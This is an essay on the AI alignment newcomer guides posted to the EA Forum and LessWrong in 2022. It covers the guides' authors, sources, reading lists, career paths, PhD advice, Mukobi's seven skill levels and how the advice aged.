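# The AI safety newcomer guides of 2022

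## What the guides were and why they appeared in 2022

AI alignment is the work of making advanced AI systems pursue what people intend. In 2022 it was still a small field, and much of its discussion took place on two websites, the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. LessWrong is a site about reasoning and AI. Its selective sister site, the Alignment Forum, hosts alignment research, and every post there also appears on LessWrong. During 2022, some people who had recently entered the field, or who advised those who wanted to, posted guides on these sites about what newcomers should read, which skills they should build, and where they could look for money and mentors. Nobody coordinated the guides, and they look like a wave only in retrospect. Most of them use "AI safety" to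 mean alignment.

A newcomer could also apply to several training programmes, which come up again and again in the guides:

- AGI Safety Fundamentals is a reading course with weekly discussion groups, designed by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can act intelligently across many domains.)
- SERI MATS, now simply MATS, pairs new alignment researchers with established mentors.
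- AI Safety Camp takes a new batch of enthusiasts each year and sets them to work on practical safety problems.
- MLAB, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp, was a competitive coding course at Redwood Research, an alignment research organisation.
- ML Safety Scholars was a training programme from the ML safety community, which also offered an introductory course and ran competitions.
- Refine was a three-month paid fellowship in London, hosted by the company Conjecture, for people with new ideas in conceptual alignment research, the kind that proceeds more by argument than by experiment.

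### Five guides and their authors

Marius Hobbhahn published *AI safety starter pack* on 28 March 2022. He had found in conversation that people trying to enter the field often did not know about existing material, so he gathered it in one place, with a line or two on each book, newsletter, course, podcast and chat group. He wrote mainly for people drawn to technical work. He called his own journey in AI safety "still very young", and reported that a vague sense that he was not up to the task, or should not start until he could do it properly, had held him back more than a lack of money or reading material.

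Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (4 June 2022) is much longer, a 39-minute read by the forum's estimate. Rogers-Smith wrote for readers who already knew the arguments for working on alignment and were considering doing the technical work themselves. He covered the kinds of job available, how to test whether one suits them, and whether to do a PhD. He also warned that some people might think the guide did net harm, since it could push readers towards one path or away from another.

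Gabriel Mukobi's *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022), published on 2 September, covers only one job, that of the research engineer, who builds and runs the experiments that alignment research depends on. It divides the preparation into seven levels, with goals for each. Mukobi was a student, and he wrote it partly to sort out his own plans and partly to help the students he would be supporting through the group Stanford AI Alignment. He was "not yet" a research engineer himself, and he had not done some of the things on his list but had "just seen them recommended".

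Joseph Bloom had even less experience, having spent about 75 hours on the subject when he posted *(My suggestions) On Beginner Steps in AI Alignment* (2022) on 22 September. He had quit his job as a data scientist after winning a grant to work out how he could contribute. He wrote for people at the same stage who were going back and forth between forum posts and advice calls. He left technical training to other guides and told readers that other resources were probably better than his.

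*A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* (2022) followed on 4 November, less than four weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Its author, who posts as zeshen, was a participant in Refine. Early on, zeshen had found alignment posts confusing because their writers took for granted a particular research agenda, meaning a set of questions based on its author's own view of the alignment problem. zeshen called the guide "the post I never had". It covers terminology, a short history, and competing views of how dangerous AI might come about. It deliberately leaves out why AI safety matters and how to get a job in it, because plenty of other material covers both.

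People were writing at least three kinds of guide for newcomers. Hobbhahn's and Bloom's posts are lists of resources, though Bloom's includes more personal advice. Rogers-Smith and Mukobi each wrote a career manual, and zeshen wrote an overview of the field. These five guides are a selection. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022), by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, is also an overview, and summarises the problem each research organisation was working on and how. The EA Forum's index page for such posts, *AI safety resources and materials*, also lists Peter Barnett's *How to become an AI safety researcher*, of 12 April, and Madhav Malhotra's *AI Safety For Dummies (Like Me)*, of 24 August.

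Forum scores, which add up readers' votes, give a rough idea of how well these posts were received. On the EA Forum, Rogers-Smith's guide has 270 points, Hobbhahn's 131, Barnett's 114 and Bloom's 36. On LessWrong, Mukobi's has 58 and zeshen's 42. Scores on the two sites are not comparable, since Rogers-Smith posted the same text on both and it has only 68 points on LessWrong. Votes also measure only approval, not whether readers followed the advice.

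### Where the advice came from

Someone with 75 hours' experience could give directions partly because the authors were mostly passing on what more senior people had told them or had already written down. The authors were open about this.

By 2022 the genre was at least four years old. In March 2018 the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours released a podcast, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018). Adam Gleave's *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (2020) was already organised like the later manuals, moving from choosing a role to preparing for it and then applying for PhDs, with advice on details such as how to write an academic CV. Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021), which answered questions from people seeking career advice, followed in January 2021. Rogers-Smith acknowledged that he had copied almost all of his account of the types of alignment job from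 Shah, and that elsewhere he had "straight-up copied" from Gleave and five others. Hobbhahn took his section on funding from a careers post by Ngo.

The closest precursors to the 2022 guides were two posts from November 2021. John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) was for people who wanted to set their own research agenda and live on grants, as Wentworth did. Four days later, Andy Jones's *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021) addressed engineers. Jones, who worked at Anthropic, an AI company with a focus on safety, argued that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released the year before, had changed what the field needed. Researchers could now look for the problems of future systems in a real one, but these experiments ran on hundreds of thousands of lines of custom software, which few people in AI safety had learned to write. Jones said that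 anyone able to write a substantial contribution to a major machine learning library should apply at once.

Jones had meant to publish a companion piece for people who were not yet that good, but the topic proved much harder than expected, and the post ended by asking readers to watch for it. The comments show that many readers wanted such a piece. About 500 people had applied to Redwood's bootcamp, and some rejected applicants were discussing whether they could get the curriculum and teach themselves in groups. One self-taught programmer complained of having heard for years that AI risk was an emergency, with the implication that only a superb programmer in the right place could do anything about it. Rogers-Smith's sections on engineering and Mukobi's seven levels in effect serve as the companion piece Jones had planned.

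The 2022 guides also drew on one another. Mukobi named Rogers-Smith's guide among his sources, Bloom sent readers to both, and Hobbhahn later updated the starter pack with links to both. This borrowing meant that a beginner's guide could pass on the judgment of people who had done the research, and the named researchers had often checked the result. Shah and Gleave both commented on Rogers-Smith's draft, and Mukobi talked to scientists or engineers at seven organisations. But agreement among the guides is weaker evidence than it appears, because four posts giving the same advice may all have taken it from one FAQ.

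### Why so many in 2022

The people who run LessWrong saw the influx in the site's posts. In October 2022 a member of the team posted *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, which counted posts under the site's six core tags: rationality, AI, world modeling, world optimization, community and practical. During 2021 none of the six accounted for more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose steeply, while the numbers for most of the other tags stayed level. People were writing about rationality as much as before, but on many days the front page showed almost nothing except AI.

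The post suggests several causes. In April Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and of LessWrong, published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, which treated failure to solve alignment as the likely outcome, and a little later he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Around the same time Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. On this account, the combination frightened many readers into taking the danger seriously, and they worked out their thoughts in posts. Meanwhile, recruitment programmes such as SERI MATS and Refine had begun to produce new people who worked on alignment full time. The team member presented all of this as an impression. The counts show that there was a jump and roughly when it happened, but not how much each cause contributed.

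Hobbhahn's guide came out on 28 March, before any of the April events, so alarm over Yudkowsky's posts cannot have prompted it. Rogers-Smith's guide contains remarks dated to April and May, so Rogers-Smith wrote some of it while the number of AI posts was climbing. But given its length and its dozen reviewers, it does not read like a reaction to the news.

There is better evidence for recruitment. zeshen wrote as a participant in Refine, Mukobi was preparing to support a student group, and Bloom had a grant to get started. Some posts also came quite directly out of programmes. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, by Ryan Kidd, Victor Warlop and Oliver Z, announced the summer round of SERI MATS, which included a two-week research trial due to end on 15 July. Four LessWrong posts that link back to the announcement went up on 18 July, and the title of one labels it as work for the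 programme. But that round began in June, too late to explain a jump in April. AGI Safety Fundamentals fits the date better. BlueDot Impact, which now runs the course, counts 450 applications and 342 offers for the 2022 round, whose participants had set out their career plans that January. Some of them probably posted in spring, but nobody seems to have checked.

There were also more places to apply to. By zeshen's chronology, Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center date from 2021, and Aligned AI, the Center for AI Safety and Conjecture from 2022. Before 2021, much of what Rogers-Smith and Mukobi describe would not have led to a job. These new organizations seem to me a stronger explanation for the manuals than anything that happened in April.

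The LessWrong team worried that the flood of AI posts would drive away people with other things to offer, and several people who replied said they were already pulling back. One had almost stopped reading the AI posts because their writers seldom cited earlier work, which made it hard to tell new ideas from reinvented ones. (zeshen's confusion as a beginner had a similar cause.) Another, a non-technical reader in a rural area, suffered severe anxiety from the subject, had hidden the AI tag, and was close to blocking the site. These are a few comments under one post, so they don't show how many readers left. The team responded partly with its own newcomer material, including a weekend-length selection of the site's founding essays.

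In the same thread, a software engineer with more than ten years' experience, three children and a house far from any city found an invitation to join the field unconvincing because it would mean starting again from the bottom, probably for less money. The guides had little for such a person. Under Bloom's post, a psychology professor said the suggestions seemed aimed at young adults starting their careers and asked for a resource for established researchers from other disciplines. Bloom replied that he did not know of one.

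## Learning the field: reading lists, courses and maps

A newcomer first had to find out what alignment researchers were working on. In *AI safety starter pack*, Hobbhahn treats this partly as a problem of confidence. He had doubted himself and found the subject so abstract that he did not know where to begin. Although he had never consciously believed any of this, it had kept him from doing more.

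Some of his remedies are arguments, such as that if AI safety may be humanity's biggest problem, at least a thousand times as many people should be working on it, so a reader's ideal position may not exist yet. Others are habits, such as studying with other people, which is more fun and makes it harder to drop out quietly. He also suggests a daily alarm as a reminder to look at the forums, where skimming the headlines is enough at first. He says readers can go as fast or as slowly as they like and ignore the latest trend. One commenter wrote that he had summarised all their hesitations.

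Hobbhahn put his first five resources roughly in order of how much background they need:

1. *The Alignment Problem*, a book for general readers by Brian Christian
2. *AGI safety from first principles*, by Richard Ngo
3. the Alignment Newsletter, in which Rohin Shah summarised new research
4. AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course Ngo designed
5. Rob Miles's YouTube channel

The forums come next on Hobbhahn's list. He recommends them mostly for people who already have the basics, since posts can be very technical. Further down, he encourages readers to write posts themselves and says that even a good summary of a relevant paper is valuable. If a reader does only one thing on the list, he writes, it should be AGI Safety Fundamentals. Ngo, who also gave feedback on Hobbhahn's draft, was responsible for two of the first five items, including this one, so anyone who followed the list would get much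 of their first picture of the problem from him.

Hobbhahn claims that two to three hours a week on this material will give a person a good understanding of the AI safety landscape within a year. That is 104 to 156 hours, or about a month of full-time work. For people who already know machine learning he gives three months, or 26 to 39 hours. This is about the length of the course alone, which Rogers-Smith puts at five hours a week for eight weeks in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. Nobody seems to have tested Hobbhahn's claim, and it depends heavily on what counts as a good understanding. Rogers-Smith thought that getting fully up to date took months of full-time study, and that 500 hours of active reading would be very good for anyone who could enjoy it and wanted views of their own. A hundred or so hours is plausibly enough to follow a conversation about the field, but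 probably not to judge which of its research is worth doing.

### zeshen's map

A reader who reached the forums could still get lost there. Someone might propose a fix for a certain kind of AI system without saying why they expected anyone to build that kind. In *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field*, zeshen attributes the confusion to the field being "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers have not agreed on what the alignment problem is or how to approach it. Some people go further and call the field non-paradigmatic, because it may never settle on one description. zeshen thinks this can be an advantage, since people who start from different descriptions will investigate different ways for things to go wrong.

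zeshen's main tool for sorting these descriptions is the threat model, which has two parts. The development model describes how AGI comes about, and the risk model describes how that AGI then leads to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Two researchers who share a risk model, such as a machine with the wrong goals taking control, can still do quite different work because they disagree about what sort of machine it will be. The paradigms on zeshen's map are mostly development models.

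The oldest is seed AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a program that reaches AGI by repeatedly improving its own source code. People were discussing it before deep learning took off, when there was little like it to experiment on. Most of the publications came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers worked on agent foundations, the theory of what it is to have goals and act on them. One of their topics was embedded agency, which is about how an agent should reason about a world it is part of.

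Prosaic AI alignment, Paul Christiano's term, starts from the possibility that ordinary machine learning will lead to AGI without any fundamental new insight into intelligence. Much of this research began in the alignment teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, with experiments on agents that learn by trial and error. As neural networks grew, more researchers took up interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a network, sometimes neuron by neuron. After GPT-3, others began to study how to train language models to be honest and harmless. zeshen counts all of this as prosaic alignment.

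Brain-like AI has its own heading, for research into how AGI might resemble the brain, with some focus on neuroscience and evolutionary biology. One commenter asked why it had a separate heading, since the idea seemed to have no peer-reviewed work behind it. zeshen conceded that it had not caught on much yet, but thought it did not fit neatly under either of the other headings.

zeshen also distinguishes three types of research. Conceptual researchers use informal argument to ask what the problem is and what a solution might look like. Theoretical researchers turn such arguments into mathematics. Applied researchers train models and run experiments, mainly on prosaic topics.

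For example, one topic on the map is goal misgeneralisation. Suppose a developer trains an agent on a video game in which a coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent is rewarded for reaching the coin, but it would earn the same reward if it had only learned to run to the right, so training does not distinguish between the two goals. If the developer then moves the coin, the agent may run straight past it, still playing skilfully. The development model is prosaic, because the agent comes out of ordinary training. The risk model is that a much more capable system does the same thing with a goal that matters. Running the experiment is applied research, while asking why training would produce a system with its own goals is conceptual research. Someone who expects seed AI might doubt that the experiment reveals much about a program that rewrites itself. A post about the coin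 might well leave all of this out, which can confuse newcomers.

zeshen told readers to take the map "with a huge grain of salt", and warned that the paradigms overlap. Self-improvement, for instance, is only a mechanism by which a system becomes more capable, and it could happen under any of them. In a later comment zeshen recommended the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's account as a better one. Aaronson calls the seed AI camp "Orthodox" and the prosaic camp "Reform".

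### Joining an agenda or forming one's own views

According to Rogers-Smith, newcomers who will choose research projects need their own views about alignment, but those who will carry out projects that others have proposed can manage without them for a long time, and perhaps for good. He reports that DeepMind was happy to talk to candidates for the second kind of job who had only very basic knowledge, such as being able to explain why systems with different final goals would pursue some of the same subgoals. Anyone who takes such a job has to trust DeepMind to pick valuable work. A student can form views gradually, but should have thought about alignment pretty carefully before choosing what to study for a PhD.

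He defines a view of one's own as a chain of reasoning that runs from reasonable beliefs about the world to a conclusion such as "this research direction might reduce the risk", with some substance behind each step and without deferring to anyone. He thinks this matters because there were few ready-made projects, and because most researchers considered most alignment research other than their own useless or even harmful. That disagreement also makes deferring harder than it sounds, since a newcomer has to choose whom to defer to. One of his exercises is to ask researchers how their work is supposed to reduce the risk, and to paraphrase the answer until they agree with the paraphrase. Another is to spend about 50 hours reading on one topic and then 50 more trying to say something new about it.

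In *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, written with Thomas Larsen, Akash (2022) warns against two related mistakes. Some newcomers think they must catch up on the literature before contributing ideas, though some kinds of ideas come more easily before they have absorbed how everyone else sees the problem. Others work on a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help solve alignment as a whole, so they don't know what a solution has to achieve. The post acknowledges that readers can overcorrect for any of the seven traps.

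Adam Shimi, who ran Refine, went further and objected to how the field taught people. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued that no existing approach looked like a full solution, so the field needed many more people attacking the problem from different angles. But nearly every attempt to produce conceptual researchers relied on mentoring by existing ones. Students picked up their mentors' knowledge, but also their "ontological commitments", Shimi's term for assumptions about what the basic parts of the problem are. These made it hard to explore a very different approach later. Shimi described SERI MATS as an "accelerated PhD" for established agendas, and thought AGI Safety Fundamentals was strongly influenced by Ngo's commitments.

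Refine was supposed to avoid this by using a generalist mentor, at first only Shimi, who would criticise participants' ideas without steering them towards an agenda. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how one can know anything about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing up the results. Shimi said they did not need to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning.

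Refine ran only one cohort, of five people including zeshen. Shimi's retrospective, Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (24 November 2022), scores the programme at zero out of five on its own target of producing researchers with radically different agendas. Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but not radically different ones. A third was still working one out, a fourth had moved to field-building, and the fifth felt they needed more training first. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and together they had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum.

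Shimi blamed the execution, beginning with recruitment. Refine advertised on effective altruist and rationalist sites, so it attracted similar people and was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. A better version would have taken more effort, while SERI MATS was already training conceptual researchers well and Shimi's own research at Conjecture seemed more neglected. Shimi had also come to doubt Refine's goal, because training people to find new directions leaves the next generation with the hard question of what would solve alignment.

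Refine cannot show whether mentoring stifles originality, because it had only five participants and they were assessed within weeks of finishing. Four of them had either engaged deeply with the field or thought a lot about alignment before they arrived. If early teaching does permanently shape how people see the problem, Refine may have reached them too late.

John Wentworth, a mentor at SERI MATS that summer, doubted that newcomers would come up with original ideas on their own. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning begin with some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI", such as an AI that interprets another AI's internals or points out flaws in its plan. Theory-minded newcomers tended to reinvent methods for inferring what humans want from what they do, as Wentworth had when starting out.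 Wentworth estimated that most newcomers need about five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful, whereas Hobbhahn assured readers that they could contribute relatively quickly.

Wentworth thought people could shorten those years by actively looking for holes in their own plans, ideally in a group that argues. Participants in SERI MATS also learned to predict his objections, in an exercise called "train a shoulder John". He thought the programme had saved the median participant about three years. He called all of these numbers subjective and tentative, and the last is his judgement of students he mentored.

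The most upvoted objections came from people who thought experienced researchers were too quick to dismiss ideas. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that training AI to help with alignment was neither crazy nor bad. He thought such approaches were reasonable directions, though nobody yet knew how to make any version work, and that newcomers' only mistake was to treat "entire research topics unto themselves" as solutions. Radford Neal pointed out that the standard reason for rejecting an idea might itself be wrong, and that a student used to a mentor's dismissals would have trouble noticing. Jan Kulveit suspected that too many people had already learned to imagine Yudkowsky's objections, and that this had harmed alignment research on average. Wentworth answered that students got very little feedback on their ideas so that they would not defer, and that the exercise was meant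 to keep the mentor's views separate from their own. One participant had several times responded to an objection from Wentworth with "yup, that's what my John model said", and still disagreed.

Later writing supports Hubinger's side of this in one respect. A forum post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, describes something very close to the newcomers' idea as the AI labs' best guess at a plan, which is to use smarter AI systems to extend human supervision and eventually have minimally aligned AGIs help with the research. That does not show the plan will work, and Wentworth remains unconvinced. *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth's later post, argues that most alignment researchers are "streetlighting", like the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Since experts could not agree whether the most common first idea was a blunder or a research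 programme, a newcomer could not safely rely on any one expert's verdict. Rogers-Smith's advice to start by learning how several researchers think, and to have a view of your own by the time you choose what to work on, suits that situation fairly well.

### How the lists aged

The reading lists went out of date quickly. A reader commented on Hobbhahn's post that the link to AGI Safety Fundamentals, the one item Hobbhahn would keep, was broken, and that they couldn't find the page even after a lot of googling. Someone suggested another address, aisafetyfundamentals.com. BlueDot Impact has since moved its AI safety courses from a separate website to its main one.

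The Alignment Newsletter fared worse. Shah started it in April 2018, and it had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's page on it. That June, Rogers-Smith called it "really good" and proposed reading the highlights of the latest 20 to 50 issues, which would take about ten hours. The newsletter was then on a long break. In issue 172, Shah apologised, admitted to being a bit tired of writing it, and said they intended to start again. Issue 173 came out as a podcast episode on 21 July 2022, and there has not been another. The archive is still useful for older papers, but it stops four months before ChatGPT's release.

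80,000 Hours' current list, *Technical AI safety upskilling resources*, includes only one of the five guides from 2022, Mukobi's, along with Andy Jones's 2021 appeal to engineers. It omits Christian's book and the Alignment Newsletter. For news it recommends sources such as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, and for practical training it recommends the curriculum of ARENA, which it also lists among its fellowships. It also has long lists of projects to try, many of them in interpretability or in evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. Hobbhahn wrote one of those lists, with more than a hundred projects. He and Mukobi, who both wrote as relative beginners in 2022, now appear under "Advice from researchers".

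The course continues in a different form. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* describes the round that began in February 2023 as eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week project, at around four hours a week. Its successor, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks, and BlueDot strongly recommends taking its 25-hour course *AGI Strategy* first. The main topics are alignment and training on human feedback, interpretability, evaluations, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) and AI control (keeping a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned). Unlike zeshen's map, this list includes evaluations and control but not agent foundations or brain-like AI. So the course now mostly teaches what zeshen treated as one paradigm among several. That is reasonable if large language models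 are the systems that most need aligning. But BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people across its courses since 2022, and Shimi's worry about everyone learning the same picture applies to them at least as much as to Ngo's first students.

People drawn to theory can instead start with *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians published in September. It lists mentoring programmes and a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, but puts its open problems first. It advises readers to pick a problem from a kind of mathematics they already know well, reduce it to an easy case that is still worth solving, and try to prove that case first.

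## Choosing a role and building the skills

Rogers-Smith's guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, sorts research jobs by role and by method. Research leads propose and direct projects, while research contributors carry out projects that others have proposed and need, above all, to do so quickly. Either role can be empirical, which means running experiments on machine learning systems, or theoretical, which means a lot of thinking and writing, some of it mathematical.

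One of these four jobs, theoretical contributor, was rare, and in May 2022 Rogers-Smith knew of such posts only at the Alignment Research Center. The guide also covers professors, who lead research but also have to teach and supervise students, and software engineers, who might build the tools for training a network too large to fit on one chip. Rogers-Smith thought newcomers should aim for software engineering only if they already had the skills, could get them quickly, or had some reason to think they could become world-class at it but not at the other jobs.

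Not all employers separated leads from contributors. DeepMind had "Research Scientists" and "Research Engineers", but at Anthropic everyone was a "Member of Technical Staff". In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Andy Jones pointed out that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and that one of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a communications protocol. Jones thought many engineers assumed an engineering job meant tidying up other people's prototypes, so they applied for research posts instead and did badly because employers judged them on the wrong things. Rogers-Smith kept the distinction mainly because project leads tended to have PhDs, though by the guide's count in April 2022, ten people without a PhD were working as leads and clearly deserved funding.

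Rogers-Smith had no strong view on which kind of work was most valuable. He advised newcomers to choose between empirical and theoretical work by personal fit, and to work out later which projects were worth doing.

### Tests of fit

Capable people are often insecure about their ability, so Rogers-Smith looked for tests that did not depend on confidence. His test for would-be empirical leads was whether they could get into one of the top 20 PhD programmes in machine learning. Very roughly, that took one paper as first author at a workshop (a smaller event attached to a conference) and another as about third author at a major conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. He admitted that publishing two papers before the final year of a degree was hard and partly luck, and suggested that some people spend a year or more after graduating as research assistants. The test is rather crude, since a talented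 student whose university has no active machine learning group could easily fail it.

He relayed three employers' tests for empirical contributors. DeepMind wrote in a May 2022 hiring post that anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours, and whose interests matched the team's, would probably get an interview. Jones's test was to write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library with a few weeks' work. Someone at Redwood Research said that people who could build a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, should probably be talking to Redwood already.

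Jones's test is the hardest of the three, and Rogers-Smith warned readers that it identified people who could contribute in their first week, not people who might be able to later. One commenter on Jones's post pointed out that you have to know a library very well to think of something it lacks. Rogers-Smith quoted only the first half of the test. In the second half, Jones would ask people for their thoughts on AI and the future, and wanted a nuanced, well-considered answer.

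For theory, a good sign was that the reader could have got into a top PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science by aiming for one from the start of their degree. Rogers-Smith's exercise for forming one's own views, 50 hours of reading and 50 of trying to say something new, also served as a test. Theorists had to judge the results themselves, whereas an engineer could show someone a working program. He told readers not to worry much if they came up with little, because the point was to find out whether they enjoyed the work and it felt productive.

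His section on theory begins "I don't know that much about theoretical work, sorry", and he apologises again under most of its headings. Part of the problem was that the field had no established organisations with theoretical projects ready to hand out. He guessed that working under a strong conceptual researcher was usually better than a PhD, and that a good PhD was better than working alone. He warned that theory was much riskier than machine learning because it built fewer transferable skills and less credibility outside the alignment community. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety career advice* (2023) is more discouraging. It tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual research is useless until it is turned into code or theorems, and that they will have to do that part themselves.

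### Whether to do a PhD

According to Rogers-Smith, the main argument for a PhD is that it can teach research taste, the judgment of which questions are worth pursuing. A good graduate should be able to set an alignment agenda and carry it out. A PhD also qualified people for some jobs that engineering experience did not. He wrote that DeepMind explicitly required one for its Research Scientists, though DeepMind wrote in its own post that it would accept comparable research skill without the degree but did not expect to see such candidates.

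However, he thought good mentorship mattered more than the degree, and some people could find it in industry. An engineer would probably earn more than $100,000. A PhD student might get stuck with a topic they no longer believed in, and the work was unstructured, with weak incentives and perhaps little support. He thought anxiety, depression or ADHD would make this harder. He suggested that undecided readers start with research, because publications help with both PhD and engineering applications, while engineering experience helps much less with a PhD application.

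The case for a PhD also depends on how soon advanced AI will arrive. Rogers-Smith wrote that PhDs did not look good if AGI was five years away, because students would probably do no useful work in time, but that this was less of an issue if it was 15 years away. A reader who applied in the winter of 2022 and started an American PhD in autumn 2023 would typically finish between 2027 and 2029, five to seven years after the guide came out. On the five-year estimate, the degree would therefore be worthwhile only if the research done during it was useful.

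Later advice moved in that direction. Ngo still recommended finding the best possible mentor, even outside alignment, but added that PhDs were long enough and timelines short enough that the mentor should be keen to supervise something relevant to alignment. By 2024 Mukobi was recommending graduate school only to people with a good career reason, an advisor they got on with and a solid idea of what they would work on. In the podcast interview *Neel Nanda on Leading a Google DeepMind Team at 26 (Part 2)*, Nanda sees a PhD as a place to gain skills and thinks students should leave early if something better comes along.

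### Mukobi's seven levels

A reader who chose engineering could turn to *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, which Mukobi modelled on role-playing games. Each level has a goal and a choice of resources:

1. **AI safety fundamentals.** Finish an introductory reading group, write something about one topic, and decide how convincing the arguments for AI risk are.
2. **Software engineering.** Program in Python at the level of an introductory university course, and learn everyday tools such as Git, which keeps track of changes to code.
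3. **Machine learning.** Learn the mathematics behind it, and train a simple neural network on a standard task such as recognising handwritten digits.
4. **Deep learning.** Write the basic training algorithms from scratch, and complete one to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each in an area such as language or vision.
5. **Transformers.** Build a model such as GPT-2 from scratch, then load the published weights into it and check that it gives the same results as the original.
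6. **Reimplementing papers.** Rebuild the main contribution of at least five research papers and test their key results.
7. **Original experiments.** Write down at least five research questions, investigate some, and share the results.

Level 6 has the best support, because all the researchers and engineers Mukobi consulted said that implementing a recent paper efficiently was a sign of a strong candidate and good practice for the job. He told readers who got this far that they were "pretty damn employable" and should start applying.

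A LessWrong commenter who hired engineers would have put Level 1 fourth or fifth, because people could learn the safety material on the job much more easily than the coding. Mukobi kept Level 1 first so that newcomers could find out early whether they believed the arguments, but said readers should keep coming back to it.

He estimated that each level would take at least 100 to 200 hours, adding "at least" after a reader objected. All seven levels would therefore take at least 700 to 1,400 hours. That is about 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week, or roughly four to eight months of full-time study. Hobbhahn's starter pack assumes two to three hours a week. At that pace, a year is enough for about one level, and all seven would take about 4.5 to 13.5 years.

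The two guides do not contradict each other, because Hobbhahn promised a good understanding of the field and Mukobi described how to become employable in it. But a newcomer who read only the starter pack could easily misjudge how long it takes to get a job.

### How long the work really takes

Mukobi's figures were informed guesses, but one person's records suggest that those for the middle levels are about right. *Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up* describes how someone with a full-time job taught themselves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, during the 2020 lockdown. The learner spent 360 hours over six months, half on missing prerequisites and half on implementing the key algorithms, and still felt "very much a beginner" at the end. Mukobi's Levels 3 and 4 cover similar material in 200 to 400 hours.

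The time estimate for Level 6 is harder to believe. A commenter on the EA Forum was surprised that reimplementing a paper was supposed to take 10 to 20 hours, and cited someone who had taken 220 hours and DeepMind's figure of a few hundred. (Level 6 no longer gives a time for each paper, so Mukobi may have removed the figure.) At 220 hours each, five papers would take 1,100 hours, nearly as long as Mukobi's upper estimate for the whole course. If the other six levels took the estimated time, the total would be 1,700 to 2,300 hours, and someone with ten hours a week would need between 3 and 4.5 years.

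That is probably too pessimistic. Level 6 requires reproducing only a paper's main contribution, and the slow examples tend to come from reinforcement learning, which is notoriously hard to reproduce. The 220-hour case is probably Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), which describes rebuilding a method for training an agent on human feedback. Rogers-Smith recommended it as evidence that such projects teach a lot but are hard, and suggested that readers begin with language models instead. DeepMind's test also required only the ability to reproduce one paper. A newcomer could reasonably reproduce one paper properly and apply without finishing the level.

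### What the guides warned about

Rogers-Smith had burned out while trying to work on alignment. He thought the field could be especially bad for some people's mental health. Believing that everyone might die is frightening, jobs were scarce, and much of what he recommended, including paper replication, was hard and had little structure. He wrote that waking up dreading work was worth paying attention to. He suggested regular screening tests for depression, anxiety and burnout, and therapy if the results were worrying.

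Mukobi thought the main danger was studying alone. He told readers that even if they had the ability, they had a high chance of failing without support, and that they should find a mentor and a few people to study with. They could, for example, agree to pay a friend $20 if they had not read a certain paper by Monday. He also warned against settling on a small niche too early, which could leave someone bored or without the skills that employers wanted. But people who never specialised would skim many areas and produce nothing, so he recommended exploring widely up to Level 5 and choosing an area in Level 6 or 7.

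Mukobi and Rogers-Smith both worried that newcomers would make AI more powerful by accident. Mukobi thought that most work before Level 6 was harmless to share, and that anyone who later produced something possibly dangerous should keep it quiet and ask a trusted researcher. Rogers-Smith was more concerned that people might take a job to build skills and then never move to the most valuable alignment work, because it is easy to convince yourself that what you are doing helps. He considered scaling up large language models "probably pretty bad", yet called Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood a safe bet as employers. A commenter was surprised that he trusted the first three, which were the leading developers of more capable AI, and asked whether he meant only their safety teams. The objection seems right to me, because a beginner could have followed his advice by taking a job scaling up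 models at one of these companies.

One newcomer's later account describes other ways a plan could go wrong. A software developer with several years of senior experience decided in 2022 to become a research engineer, and allowed about six months for it. They completed a bootcamp, but its stipend was not a stable income. After Russia invaded Ukraine they emigrated, while trying to study a new field in a language they could not yet read fast enough. They also spent too long reading and taking notes on the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum when they were clearly better suited to engineering. In 2023 they spent 453 hours on one AI Safety Camp project, which led to a workshop paper, and afterwards thought they should have stopped months earlier and published what they had. About three weeks' work on an evaluation for a bounty programme run by the UK government's AI safety institute helped them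 more than either of two much longer training programmes.

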